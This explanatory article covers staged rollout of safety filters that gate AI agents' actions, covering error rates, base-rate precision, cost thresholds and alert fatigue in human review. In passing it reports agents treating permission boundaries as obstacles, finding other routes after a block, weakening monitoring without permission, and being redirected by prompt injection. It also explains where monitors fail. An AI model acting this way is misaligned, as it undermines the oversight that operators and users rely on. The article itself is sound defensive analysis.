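# Staged rollout of safety filters with high false-positive rates in deployed AI agents

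## What a safety filter in an AI agent does, and why its error rates are unknown at launch

A safety filter is an automated check on an AI agent's actions that works separately from the agent's own judgment. It can log, question, block or reroute an action. Developers often have to release a filter before they know how often it is wrong, and one that raises many false alarms disrupts a lot of ordinary work. Staged rollout means releasing the filter in steps, so that developers learn more about its error rates at each step while limiting the harm from its mistakes.

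An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools such as a command line, a browser or a company's software. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses much the same definition. Each use of a tool, such as running a command or sending a web request, is an action.

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on a program's code. Some branches exist only on the programmer's machine, and others are on a server shared with colleagues. The agent lists the branches on the server, picks those whose names match a pattern, and prepares a command to delete them. This example is adapted from a real incident in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which gives three reasons to block the command: the request was vague, the deletion is irreversible, and the programmer may have meant only the local branches.

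A filter could record the command and let it run, ask the programmer to confirm it, refuse it, or hand the request to a less capable model. OpenAI uses a separate model to check the agent's actions, although the agent could in principle do this itself. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) explains that training pushes the main agent to finish the task, so it tends to treat a permission boundary as an obstacle.

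### Right and wrong decisions

Most safety filters use a classifier, a model that assigns a case to a category, here "harmful" or "harmless". If the programmer wanted to delete only local branches, deleting the shared ones is harmful and the filter is right to flag the command. If the team had agreed to delete those shared branches, flagging the same command is a false positive. A false negative is a harmful deletion that the filter lets through. The table sorts 10,000 actions in this way, using invented counts.

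| Invented counts | Filter flags it | Filter lets it through | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful action | 40 (correct) | 10 (false negatives) | 50 |
| Harmless action | 199 (false positives) | 9,751 (correct) | 9,950 |
| Total | 239 | 9,761 | 10,000 |

Five rates follow from the table:

- False positive rate: the share of harmless actions that the filter flags, 199 of 9,950, or 2%.
- False negative rate: the share of harmful actions that it misses, 10 of 50, or 20%.
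- Precision: the share of flags that are correct, 40 of 239, or about 17%.
- Flag rate: the share of all actions that the filter flags, rightly or wrongly, 239 of 10,000, or about 2.4%.
- Base rate: the share of all actions that are harmful, 50 of 10,000, or 0.5%.

The false positive rate, which is the share of harmless actions that get flagged, is easy to confuse with precision, which is the share of flags that are correct. A user who complains that most of the filter's warnings are wrong is talking about precision. The complaint is true of this filter even though it flags only one harmless action in fifty, because harmless actions are so much more common than harmful ones that the false flags outnumber the correct ones.

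### Moving the threshold

Most classifiers produce a score, and the developer picks a threshold above which the score counts as a flag. Raising the threshold reduces both false positives and correct flags. In the invented example, a higher threshold might cut false positives from 199 to 50 and correct flags from 40 to 30. The false positive rate would then fall to 0.5%, and the false negative rate would double to 40%.

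Real filters show the same tradeoff. Anthropic tested a fast check that was instructed to err toward blocking. It flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. When a slower check re-examined the flagged actions, the false-positive rate fell to 0.4% and the miss rate rose to 17%. Adding a second check is different from raising the threshold, but both reduce false alarms and increase misses.

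A small change in a filter's threshold can also greatly change how many attacks it catches. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) studied detectors for jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to make a model produce something it would otherwise refuse. With one detector on the model Llama-2, a threshold change that raised the false positive rate from 5.4% to 7.6% also raised detection of one family of attacks from 11% to 100%.

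The right setting for a filter depends on how much harm each kind of error does, and people often have to guess at that. In *"In vivo" spam filtering*, Fawcett collected the choices that researchers had made for e-mail. One group required a score of 0.999 before calling a message spam. The organizers of a contest capped false positives at 1% without giving a reason. Fawcett concluded that only the recipient knows how much a lost message matters. OpenAI chose to have an automated code reviewer catch somewhat fewer problems so that its flags would be more trustworthy, reasoning that people bypass a tool that raises too many false alarms.

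### Why nobody knows the rates before release

Harmful actions are rare, so developers have few to test on. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls by customers' agents, Anthropic estimated that 0.8% were irreversible, and most of those, such as sending an e-mail to a customer, are presumably harmless. The 17% miss rate above is based on nine misses in 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. An action entered that set only if an agent attempted something dangerous in a real session and someone noticed and labeled it. Trębacz and colleagues had the same shortage at OpenAI, so they tested their filter's ability to catch dangerous actions on partly synthetic cases. Their illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions contains seven denials.

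Developers have plenty of harmless actions to test a filter on, but the false positive rate they measure depends on those actions as much as on the filter. To aim for a 5% rate, a developer runs the classifier over a collection of harmless prompts and sets the threshold at the score that only 5% of them exceed. Tehabsim and colleagues did this with 200 prompts from a curated collection of instructions, then applied the thresholds to prompts that real people had typed to chatbots. One detector's false positive rate was between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on which language model it was monitoring. The small size of the collection did not explain the gap, because a threshold set on an equally small set of real prompts produced fewer false alarms. Setting a higher threshold based on real prompts brought the rate back near 5%, but on Llama-2 it also reduced the average detection rate from 96.5%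 to 57%.

A filter's false-positive rate also depends on the subject matter. The classifier in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) wrongly flagged 1.5% of the questions in one chemistry set and 26% of those in a harder one. A filter may therefore seriously disrupt a chemist's work even if it causes the developer's own staff little trouble.

Because harm is rare, developers can build test tasks in which it is common, but this makes the tests less like live traffic. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, gave coding agents vague maintenance instructions, including some to delete stale branches. In between 55.8% and 67.8% of the runs in which the agent acted, it touched the wrong object or did more than the task required. The share of everyday actions that are harmful is far smaller, so developers can learn almost nothing about a filter's precision in use from its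 precision on such a test.

The error rates can change just as much. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the filter in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks and judged 253 actions. The filter correctly blocked 27 and correctly allowed 89, wrongly blocked 22, and let 115 harmful ones through. Its miss rate was 81%, compared with the 17% Anthropic had reported, and its false positive rate was 19.8%, compared with 0.4%. Part of the gap comes from 93 file edits that the filter does not examine by design, but even among the actions it did examine, it missed 70% of the harmful ones. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference to the workload and do not accuse Anthropic of measuring badly. A miss rate therefore means little without a description of the actions used to measure it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude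 Code* (2026) includes a similar warning about a 7% miss rate on synthetic attacks.

Even with plenty of representative traffic, someone has to decide which actions were harmful, and for an agent that usually depends on what the user had authorised. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 scenarios in which the operation stays the same and only the evidence of permission changes. For example, a refund is allowed while an employee's delegation is active and forbidden once the employer has revoked it. Three security experts labelled the 200 resulting cases and agreed unanimously on 186, but they had a written policy and the relevant evidence. In real sessions, the labeller must decide whether a remark such as "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes) authorises overwriting the shared history. In most of the misses that Anthropic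 examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented.

A user may also approve a command without approving all of its effects. In one case from *Shall We Approve?* (2026), a user told an agent to deploy a project by running a particular tool, and the tool also overwrote a source file. Labellers will call the action harmless if they judge it by the instruction, but harmful if they judge it by the result. Such borderline cases are probably more common among the actions a filter flags than in ordinary traffic, so the labelling rule can noticeably change the reported number of false positives.

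Attackers cause some harmful agent actions. In a prompt injection, for example, an attacker redirects the agent by hiding instructions in a web page or file it will read. Releasing a filter gives attackers new ways to study it. Fawcett reports that when spam filters began scanning messages for telltale words, spammers broke up the words with stray punctuation and invisible web code. The base rate of spam also changed, ranging from 32% to 90% of one person's daily mail within a single month. The detection rates in *Beyond AUROC* come from published attacks that their makers had not tuned against the detectors, so the rates probably overstate how well a filter would perform against a determined attacker.

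Finally, the filter changes the traffic it judges. *Performative Prediction* (2020) named this general problem and gave the example of a bank that charges a higher interest rate because it predicts a high risk of default, which then affects whether the borrower can pay. A later survey, *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), uses D(θ) for the distribution of cases that arises once a model with parameters θ is in use. A test before launch measures errors on traffic without the filter, but after launch the filter will face D(θ), which nobody has observed yet.

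An agent's behavior starts to change with the first block. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) ran twelve coding agents on 89 tasks with and without strict limits on network access, files and privileges. Some agents retried a denied action, some found another way and some gave up. Success rates fell by 7 to 18 percentage points and the average cost of a task rose by 16% to 167%, with no reliable link between the two. These restrictions were fixed and didn't involve a classifier, but an agent blocked by a filter faces the same choice. One mistaken block can therefore lead to several more attempts, each of which the filter must also judge.

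Users also change their behavior in response to safety controls. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI staff using an older system of approval prompts had permitted every command beginning with "python", which lets an agent do almost anything. Jing and colleagues warn that repeated false denials may lead people to disable a filter. This removes the protection and can also distort the measurements. If the people with the most false alarms switch the filter off, their harmless actions are no longer counted and the false positive rate appears to fall.

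### The stages of a rollout, and two ways to begin

A rollout usually starts with an offline test, in which the developer runs the filter on stored or constructed cases. In shadow mode, the filter runs on live traffic and records its decisions without acting on them. This tests it on real requests but does not show reactions to a block. Enforcement, when the filter's decisions take effect, often begins as an opt-in. Promotion to default then turns the filter on for everyone who has not opted out. Revision continues after that, as the developer corrects, narrows or withdraws the filter. Developers can skip or repeat stages, and a substantial change to the classifier is a reason to go back to the offline test.

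Developers differ in how much they let a filter block at the start. One approach is to have the filter only record at first, then let it block more as evidence accumulates. While the filter is only recording, harmless work continues, but any harm it would have stopped goes ahead unless another safeguard catches it. This approach is reasonable where mistakes are mostly reversible or a person still approves risky actions.

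The opposite approach is to start with a broad filter and narrow it over time. The filter blocks almost everything near a dangerous subject from the first day, and the developer unblocks harmless cases as the classifier improves. Until then, legitimate users have harmless requests blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) defends this approach for subjects where a single misuse could be catastrophic and where the alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months.

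A filter that only records the actions it flags still lets them run, so the developer can see what they led to. If the filter blocks actions from the start, the developer has to judge from the request alone whether a blocked action would have done any harm.

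## Estimating how many false alarms a filter will raise

Before switching a filter on, a developer can estimate how many false alarms it will raise by multiplying its error rates by the traffic it will face. Suppose, as an invented example, that agents take 1,000,000 actions, of which 100 are dangerous. Suppose also that the filter has the false positive rate of 0.4% and the false negative rate of 17% that Anthropic measured for auto mode, the filter in Claude Code.

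This filter catches 83 of the dangerous actions and misses 17. It also blocks 0.4% of the 999,900 harmless actions, or about 4,000. Only 83 of roughly 4,083 blocks are correct, so precision is about 2%. In general, if π is the base rate, TPR the share of dangerous actions caught and FPR the false positive rate:

precision = (π × TPR) / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

Catching more of the dangerous actions would hardly raise the filter's precision, which would still be only 2.4% if it caught all 100. For half the blocks to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.008%, or one in every 12,000 harmless actions.

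The base rate matters just as much, and it is usually the figure developers know least well. This table keeps the filter the same and changes only the number of dangerous actions, which is invented.

| Dangerous actions per million (invented) | Caught | False blocks | Precision | False blocks per catch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 8 | 4,000 | 0.2% | 482 |
| 100 | 83 | 4,000 | 2% | 48 |
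| 1,000 | 830 | 3,996 | 17% | 4.8 |
| 10,000 | 8,300 | 3,960 | 68% | 0.5 |

The number of false blocks barely changes with the base rate, so a developer can forecast it without knowing that rate. The forecast does require an accurate false positive rate. Anthropic measured its 0.4% on 10,000 tool calls by its own employees, so the figure is based on about 40 false blocks. Allowing only for sampling error, the true rate could plausibly be between 0.29% and 0.54%, or 2,900 to 5,400 false blocks in the example. Different traffic could change the number far more. The 19.8% rate that Ji, Li and colleagues found on deliberately ambiguous tasks would mean nearly 200,000 false blocks.

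Published precision figures are often calculated for traffic in which harm is much more common than this. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors that try to predict misbehavior, counts a monitor as informative if it misses at most 25% of cases and has a precision of at least 70% at a base rate of 8%. The 8% is the rate of malicious user queries, which the benchmark uses as the closest available proxy for how often models misbehave. Auto mode's rates would give a precision of 95% at that base rate, so the filter would pass, but its precision in the invented traffic is 2%.

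### From actions to sessions

Users notice false blocks by the session, meaning one continuous piece of work with an agent. If a filter wrongly blocks each harmless action with probability f, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false block in n harmless actions is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. At a false positive rate of 0.4%, that chance is 18% for a session of 50 actions, 55% for 200, and 98% for 1,000. To keep it to 10% for a 200-action session, the developer would need a false positive rate of about 0.05%.

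The n in this formula should include only the kinds of actions the developer used to measure f. Auto mode allows file reads, searches and edits inside the project without running its classifier on them. If half of the 200 actions were exempt (an invented share) and the 0.4% applied only to the rest, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 33%.

In practice the errors are not independent. The classifier reads the same user messages each time it judges an action, so one vaguely worded request can cause several false blocks. A blocked agent may also try a similar action next. Some kinds of work are also harder to judge than others. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) tested detectors that search records of finished sessions for signs of prompt injection. One detector flagged 12% of ordinary harmless sessions but 39%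 of the harmless sessions that were hard to tell from attacks. Hiding the names of all the tools, to imitate tools the detector had never seen, raised its overall false positive rate from 19% to 66%. A company whose agents rely on an in-house tool could therefore get false alarms in many of its sessions.

When false blocks cluster, fewer sessions have any, but those sessions have more of them. Suppose, with invented rates, that 90% of sessions have a false positive rate of 0.1% and the other 10% have a rate of 3.1%, so the average is still 0.4%. About 26% of 200-action sessions then have at least one false block, compared with 55% if every session had the average rate. The sessions with the higher rate average more than six false blocks each.

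Clustering also matters for any rule that counts repeated blocks. Auto mode stops the agent and turns to the user after three denials in a row. If errors were independent, roughly one in 79,000 sessions of 200 actions would have three false blocks in a row. But if each false block had a 50% chance of leading to another (also an invented figure), a quarter of first false blocks would be followed by two more.

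The only real figure to compare with the 55% comes from *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), which reports that about 10% of session transcripts at Gusto, a software company, included a denial. That count includes both correct and false blocks. It is consistent with independent errors at a rate of 0.4% if sessions had about 26 examined actions each, but also with longer sessions and clustered errors, or with a lower error rate. Anthropic presents the figure as evidence that auto mode does useful work without slowing legitimate tasks, but showing that would require checking which denials were correct.

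A developer who has complete sessions can avoid the independence assumption. For each harmless session, the developer takes the highest score that any action received, then sets the threshold so that only, say, 10% of sessions exceed it. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) tested monitors that limit false alarms over a whole sequence in this general way, using step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems. Most stayed within their limits, but one exceeded its 5% and 10% limits with one model. Each session counts as a single observation, so 10,000 actions from 50 sessions provide only 50 observations. Some developers can't use this method. Anthropic, for example, has no reliable way to group requests from customers' own agents into sessions.

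### Axelsson's base-rate argument

Computer security researchers faced the same problem in the 1990s with intrusion detection systems, which search computer logs for signs of a break-in. Stefan Axelsson (1999) argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that false alarms limit the usefulness of such a system more than missed intrusions do. The base-rate fallacy is judging a test by its accuracy while ignoring how rare its target is.

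Axelsson imagined a small site with a few tens of workstations that produces 1,000,000 log records a day. The site has two attempted intrusions a day, and each leaves traces in ten records, so a given record has a 20 in 1,000,000 chance, or 0.002%, of belonging to an intrusion. One security officer, who probably has other duties, responds to the alarms. Axelsson assumed that the officer could tolerate at most about half of the alarms being false.

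With these numbers, the precision formula shows that the false alarm rate must be very low for most alarms to be real. Even if the system detects every intrusion, a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 gives a precision of only 66%. With a more realistic detection rate of 70%, precision is 58%. Axelsson grouped the records into 100,000 events a day, so a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 would produce 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones. Precision would then be about 2%, the same as in the invented agent traffic, where dangerous actions are five times as common and the false positive rate is four times as high.

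A year later, Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* compared this requirement with published test results. Systems that flagged unusual behavior had false alarm rates orders of magnitude too high. Some that looked for known attack patterns came close, but Axelsson doubted their results would hold in the field. The 50% tolerance came from studies of operators in power stations, mills and ships, because nobody had run such experiments on intrusion alarms. Axelsson also called the base rate subjective and admitted treating ten records as one event was a simplification.

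The same arithmetic applies to agents. In Abbasi and colleagues' tests, one detector had an AUROC of 0.879. (AUROC measures how well a detector ranks harmful cases above harmless ones; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.) At a 2% attack rate, its precision was 7.6%, or about 12 false alerts for every correct one. The researchers also audited eleven earlier evaluations, in which attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test cases. *StepShield* (2026) did adjust for the base rate. It calculated a precision of 60% for a language-model monitor that catches 95.4% of rogue cases and flags 5.6% of harmless ones, when 8.1% of all cases are rogue. If only 2% were rogue, the monitor's precision would be 26%.

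Axelsson's concern about units also applies here. If each of the 100 dangerous actions in the invented traffic falls in a different session of 200 actions, the base rate is 0.01% of actions but 2% of sessions. Abbasi and colleagues' 2% refers to sessions, so it is closer to the base rate in the invented traffic than it looks.

The definition of harm can shift the base rate even more. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found severe monitor evasion, in which an agent weakens monitoring or review without permission, in 1.9% of sessions in a public collection of real coding transcripts. OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts in tens of millions of runs (less than 0.01%), according to SecurityBrief New Zealand, and many of those alerts came from deliberate tests. The first rate is more than a hundred times the second, and neither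 measures how often agents do what a particular filter is meant to block. To estimate that, a developer has to label a sample of traffic using the filter's own definition of harm.

Axelsson's conclusion that low precision makes a system useless transfers less well to agents than the rest of the argument. Axelsson's alarms went to a person, who would learn to ignore them. When auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually finds another way, so Anthropic counts a false positive as a single retry. A precision of 2% may therefore be acceptable, though it would be much less so if every block interrupted someone.

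A defender can also respond to low precision by waiting for more evidence. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies, under which the defender does not act on every alarm as it arrives. This could work when an agent gradually probes for passwords, but it does not help when a single command deletes a database.

### Setting the threshold by cost

Spam-filtering researchers set the threshold according to how harmful each kind of error is. *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail* (Sahami, Dumais et al., 1998) classed a message as junk only if its model gave a probability above 99.9%, because losing a legitimate message is far worse than seeing a junk one. *An Evaluation of Naive Bayesian Anti-Spam Filtering* (Androutsopoulos, Koutsias et al., 2000) gave the general formula for the threshold.

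Suppose wrongly passing a message is a loss of 1 and wrongly blocking one is a loss of λ. If a message has probability p of being spam, passing it has an expected loss of p, and blocking it has an expected loss of λ(1 − p). Blocking has the lower expected loss when p > λ(1 − p), which rearranges to p > λ/(1 + λ).

Androutsopoulos and colleagues chose λ according to what happens to a blocked message. They compared each filter with having no filter by using a total cost ratio, which divides the harm from letting all the spam through by the harm from the filter's errors. If the ratio is below 1, the filter does more harm than good.

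| λ | Block if the probability of spam exceeds | What happens to a blocked message | Best total cost ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 999 | 99.9% | Deleted | 2.86 |
| 9 | 90% | Returned with a request to resend, counting the sender's extra work | 3.94 |
| 1 | 50% | Returned with a request to resend, ignoring the sender's extra work | 5.66 |

The filter scored 2.86 only when it used exactly 300 words as evidence, a setting at which it blocked no legitimate mail. Another version caught 74% of the spam with a precision of 99.4% but scored 0.23, over four times worse than no filter by this measure. It had wrongly blocked about two of the 2,893 messages, and at λ = 999 those errors outweighed the 355 spam messages it caught. Androutsopoulos and colleagues concluded that the filter was not safe to use if blocked mail was deleted, but was useful if senders could resend.

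The formula needs a real probability, and classifier scores often aren't one. Sahami and colleagues acknowledged that their model's probabilities were probably inaccurate, and kept the 99.9% threshold because it looked reasonable when they examined the scores. The problem is worse when harm is rare. Suppose a developer has checked the scores against a test set in which half the actions are harmful, and a score of 99.9% there does mean a 99.9% probability of harm. In traffic where one action in 10,000 is harmful, the same score means a probability of about 9%.

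Many language-model classifiers produce no score. The fast first stage of auto mode, for example, answers only yes or no. With an open model, a developer can recover a score from the probability the model assigned to its answer, as Abbasi and colleagues did with one monitor.

### The break-even ratio

With agents, unlike with spam, a wrongly passed action can often do far more damage than a false block. Suppose passing a dangerous action does C times as much damage as a false block. Then λ is 1/C and the threshold becomes 1/(1 + C). If C is 1,000, the filter should block any action with more than about a 0.1% chance of being dangerous, even though nearly all the blocks near that threshold will be mistakes.

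The same reasoning gives a quick test of a whole filter. In the invented traffic, the filter makes about 4,000 false blocks to catch 83 dangerous actions, or about 48 for each catch. It is therefore worth using if an average dangerous action does more harm than about 48 false blocks. If a false block wastes 30 seconds (an invented figure), 48 of them waste 24 minutes, and accidentally deleting colleagues' branches could easily waste more. If a false block halts an unattended job and wastes ten minutes, an average dangerous action would have to waste more than about eight hours to justify the filter.

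The ratio of 48 is based on the assumption that every dangerous action the filter catches would otherwise have done its full damage. If backups or another safeguard would have prevented half of that damage, the ratio doubles to 96. The calculation also assumes that the alternative is no filter. Anthropic takes the user's alternative into account when it discusses the 17% miss rate, calling auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had been skipping permission checks but arguably a step backward for those who carefully approve each action.

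A filter can pass this test and still be too strict. On the invented traffic, auto mode's first stage alone, with a false positive rate of 8.5%, would catch about 93 dangerous actions and make about 85,000 false blocks, or 910 per catch. If a dangerous action does as much harm as 1,000 false blocks, using this stage alone is better than having no filter. But it catches only about ten more dangerous actions than the full two-stage filter and makes 81,000 more false blocks, or nearly 7,800 per extra catch. A developer comparing two settings should therefore look at the extra false blocks per extra catch.

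### Where the cost comparison fails

Harmful actions vary so much in severity that a single one can dominate the average. When Anthropic graded harmful actions in real sessions from 0 to 10, overwriting a scratch file scored 0, deleting rows from a production database scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10. Suppose, using invented figures, that 82 of the 83 caught actions would each have done as much harm as five false blocks, and the last would have done as much as 100,000. The average is about 1,200, far above the break-even point of 48, but it falls to 5 without that one action. Whether the filter is worthwhile then depends almost entirely on whether it catches the worst case, which is hard to predict from an overall miss rate.

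Some false blocks also do more harm than others. Sahami and colleagues tried their filter on one user's mail for a week. It caught 36 of 45 junk messages and blocked three legitimate ones. At λ = 999, which counts each blocked legitimate message as 999 missed junk messages, that result is about 67 times worse than using no filter. But the researchers found that one of the three was junk mail someone had forwarded and the other two were news stories the user didn't much care about, so they judged the filter practical. With agents, the harm also grows as blocks accumulate, because the first may only force a retry while a later one may stop the session or lead the user to turn the filter off.

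A total also doesn't show who bears the harm. Androutsopoulos and colleagues' λ = 1 is reasonable only if the recipient doesn't care about the extra work imposed on senders. With a coding agent, the user deals with the false blocks, while the harm from a deleted branch or leaked file may fall on colleagues or customers. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at Gusto, told Vorwerck that users have to weigh the time saved against possible mistakes and "how catastrophic that would be". He checks each action by hand when working on production systems. A user who considers only their own losses will set the threshold too high for everyone else. A developer who looks only at the total may accept a filter that makes work miserable for one group, such as users in the tenth of sessions with six false blocks each.

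The calculation gives no useful guidance for the most extreme harms. If C is a billion, the filter should block anything with more than a one-in-a-billion chance of being dangerous, and no test can measure a probability that small. The result also depends almost entirely on the guess at C. For these harms, a developer has to decide which subjects or actions to block outright and how much legitimate work to give up.

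## Deciding how much people can review

A common plan for an error-prone filter is to send doubtful cases to a person. This works for a handful of cases a day, but with thousands, people leave most unread or stop looking closely. Security staff call this alert fatigue. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of research, measures it by the share of alerts left undecided, the false positive rate, and the drop in decision quality. Fatigue has set in when any of these exceeds what the organization can tolerate.

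Because most flagged cases are harmless, a reviewer gets used to approving and then has to notice the one case that is different.

### How closely people read permission prompts

In a study published in August 2026, Anthropic tested whether 1,053 paid professional testers would approve a clearly dangerous command. The testers worked on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to the dangerous command, and the research vendor running the sessions recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it never ran anything dangerous.

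The testers refused the command in 143 of 1,053 sessions, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that a tester had approved. The testers refused only six that auto mode allowed, so adding their refusals would have raised the share caught from 89% to just under 90%.

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but part of the drop may occur because testers who click through quickly are more likely to reach 50 prompts.

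With this many testers, sampling error is small, but it is less clear how well the result carries over to ordinary work. The testers had no code of their own at risk, and people may take less care over a paid exercise than over their own projects. Each saw a single planted command whose danger was plain from the text, which probably made it easier for the filter to catch than the overreach in real sessions, where auto mode missed 17%. Anthropic did not report how often the testers refused harmless commands, so the study compares only the rates of missed dangerous commands. Anthropic also has an interest in the result because it makes the filter that performed better.

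People did better in two experiments where bad requests were common. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers each reviewed twelve requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. Volunteers who saw an ordinary approval prompt stopped 45% of the bad ones. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People approving each action blocked about six percentage points more of the overreach than an automated reviewer did, but the study was too small to establish a difference of that size. The tasks also differed from Anthropic's in other ways, and neither experiment resembles a working day in which a user may see dozens of harmless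 prompts before a bad one.

Data from real use also suggests that people pay little attention to single prompts. When Anthropic introduced auto mode, it found that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and its August 2026 figure was 97%. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most prompts concern harmless commands. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of single actions. Anthropic interprets this as people scrutinizing plans more. Part of the gap may be because a plan offers more to disagree with, and a user can reject one as clumsy without thinking it dangerous.

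Many users avoid the prompts. According to Anthropic, 62% had either used the mode that bypasses permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in the bypass mode. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines 290 public reports of agents misusing files and finds that weak user review contributed to the problem in 105. In 80 of these reports, actions were approved automatically. In 31, the prompt did not show what the command would do. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine whatever the script contains. These are public complaints, so they can't show how often such failures happen.

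Knowing about security or privacy problems with agents doesn't seem to make people review agents' actions more carefully. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. It found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review, as did 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. The rate was 70% among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents and 43% among those who didn't, and the association remained after the researchers adjusted for how much people used agents.

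### What security analysts mean by a false positive

Companies have long employed people to review alerts in security operations centers, the teams that watch an organization's networks for attacks. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 in seven such centers. The title comes from a lead analyst who said, "We know 99% of the alarms we generate are false positives," and added that the team still had to look at them. This was one person's estimate, and others varied widely. One survey respondent found one real threat in every 100 alerts, and another found 50 in every 200.

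When the researchers asked what counted as a false positive, analysts distinguished false alarms, which go off when nothing relevant has happened, from benign triggers, which correctly detect something the organization has a legitimate reason to allow. One monitoring tool correctly kept reporting outdated versions of Java at companies that knew they were running them. Another customer apparently sold a fold-down side table called a "drop table", which is also a command for deleting part of a database. Every sale set off an alarm, and the analysts couldn't switch the rule off because it also caught real attacks. Alahmadi and colleagues concluded that most of the 99% were benign triggers.

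The same distinction applies to AI agents. A flag on an agreed deletion of shared branches is a benign trigger, because the filter correctly identified what the command does but had no information about the agreement. Improving the filter's ability to recognize deletions won't help, nor will sending the case to a reviewer who doesn't know about the agreement. A developer reviewing flags should therefore count these cases separately from those in which the filter misclassified the command.

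Reviewers who are blamed for every miss but not for false blocks are likely to escalate too many alarms. Analysts who monitored other companies' networks told Alahmadi and colleagues that they did this because they feared fines or looking incompetent if they missed something. The study was small, and most of the centers were British and in the security industry, so it is better evidence of how these problems arise than of how common they are.

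*Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) cites a 2023 survey in which teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day and could not act on 67% of them. The survey was by Vectra AI, a security vendor with an interest in high numbers. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, found that analysts were often right about true threats but struggled to justify their decisions with accurate evidence. A developer who wants to use reviewers' decisions to correct a filter should therefore have a second person check some of those decisions.

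### The 2013 Target breach

In late 2013, attackers stole details of about 40 million payment cards from Target, an American retailer, along with personal data on up to 70 million customers. The Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), a majority staff report, reconstructed the events from press reports and expert analyses. The attackers entered the network on November 12. On November 30 they installed software to move the card data out, and Target's FireEye detection system raised an alert. More alerts followed around December 2, when the attackers updated the software and data began to leave. Target's security team did not react to the alerts, and it had not allowed FireEye to delete such software automatically. The company learned of the breach from the Justice Department on December 12.

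According to Target, some of the intruders' activity reached its analysts, who evaluated it. A spokeswoman quoted in Dark Reading's *Target Ignored Data Breach Alarms* said the team had decided that it "did not warrant immediate follow up". Mulligan (2014), in *Protecting Personal Consumer Information from Cyber Attacks and Data Breaches*, testified as the company's chief financial officer that its systems logged more than a billion activities a day. Software narrowed these to a few hundred events for the analysts, who opened dozens of cases.

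*CORTEX* (2025), a paper on automated alert review, cites the Target breach as an example of analysts overwhelmed by noisy alerts. But the Senate staff wrote only that Target's team could have taken the alert for a false positive if the system was alarming frequently. A large team can read a few hundred events a day, but the FireEye alert had the generic name "malware.binary", which gave an analyst little indication of what was at stake. Even with a short queue, reviewers may still lack the evidence or time they need to reach the right decision.

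Alahmadi and colleagues describe disabling automatic deletion as a common choice. After many false positives, security teams stop trusting their tools to act alone, because a mistaken action could disrupt the business. If an agent's safety filter raises many false alarms, its operators can likewise stop letting it block actions, which leaves everything to the overloaded reviewers.

### Setting a review budget

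A developer can avoid this by first setting a review budget, meaning the number of cases that people can examine properly in a day, and then working out how many flags the filter may raise:

flags per day = reviewers × minutes each spends reviewing ÷ minutes per flag

In the earlier invented example, agents take a million actions a day and the filter flags about 4,000 of them. If each flag takes five minutes to review (also an invented figure), reviewing them all takes about 333 hours a day. That would require about 42 people reviewing for eight hours without a break, or 56 people reviewing for six hours each.

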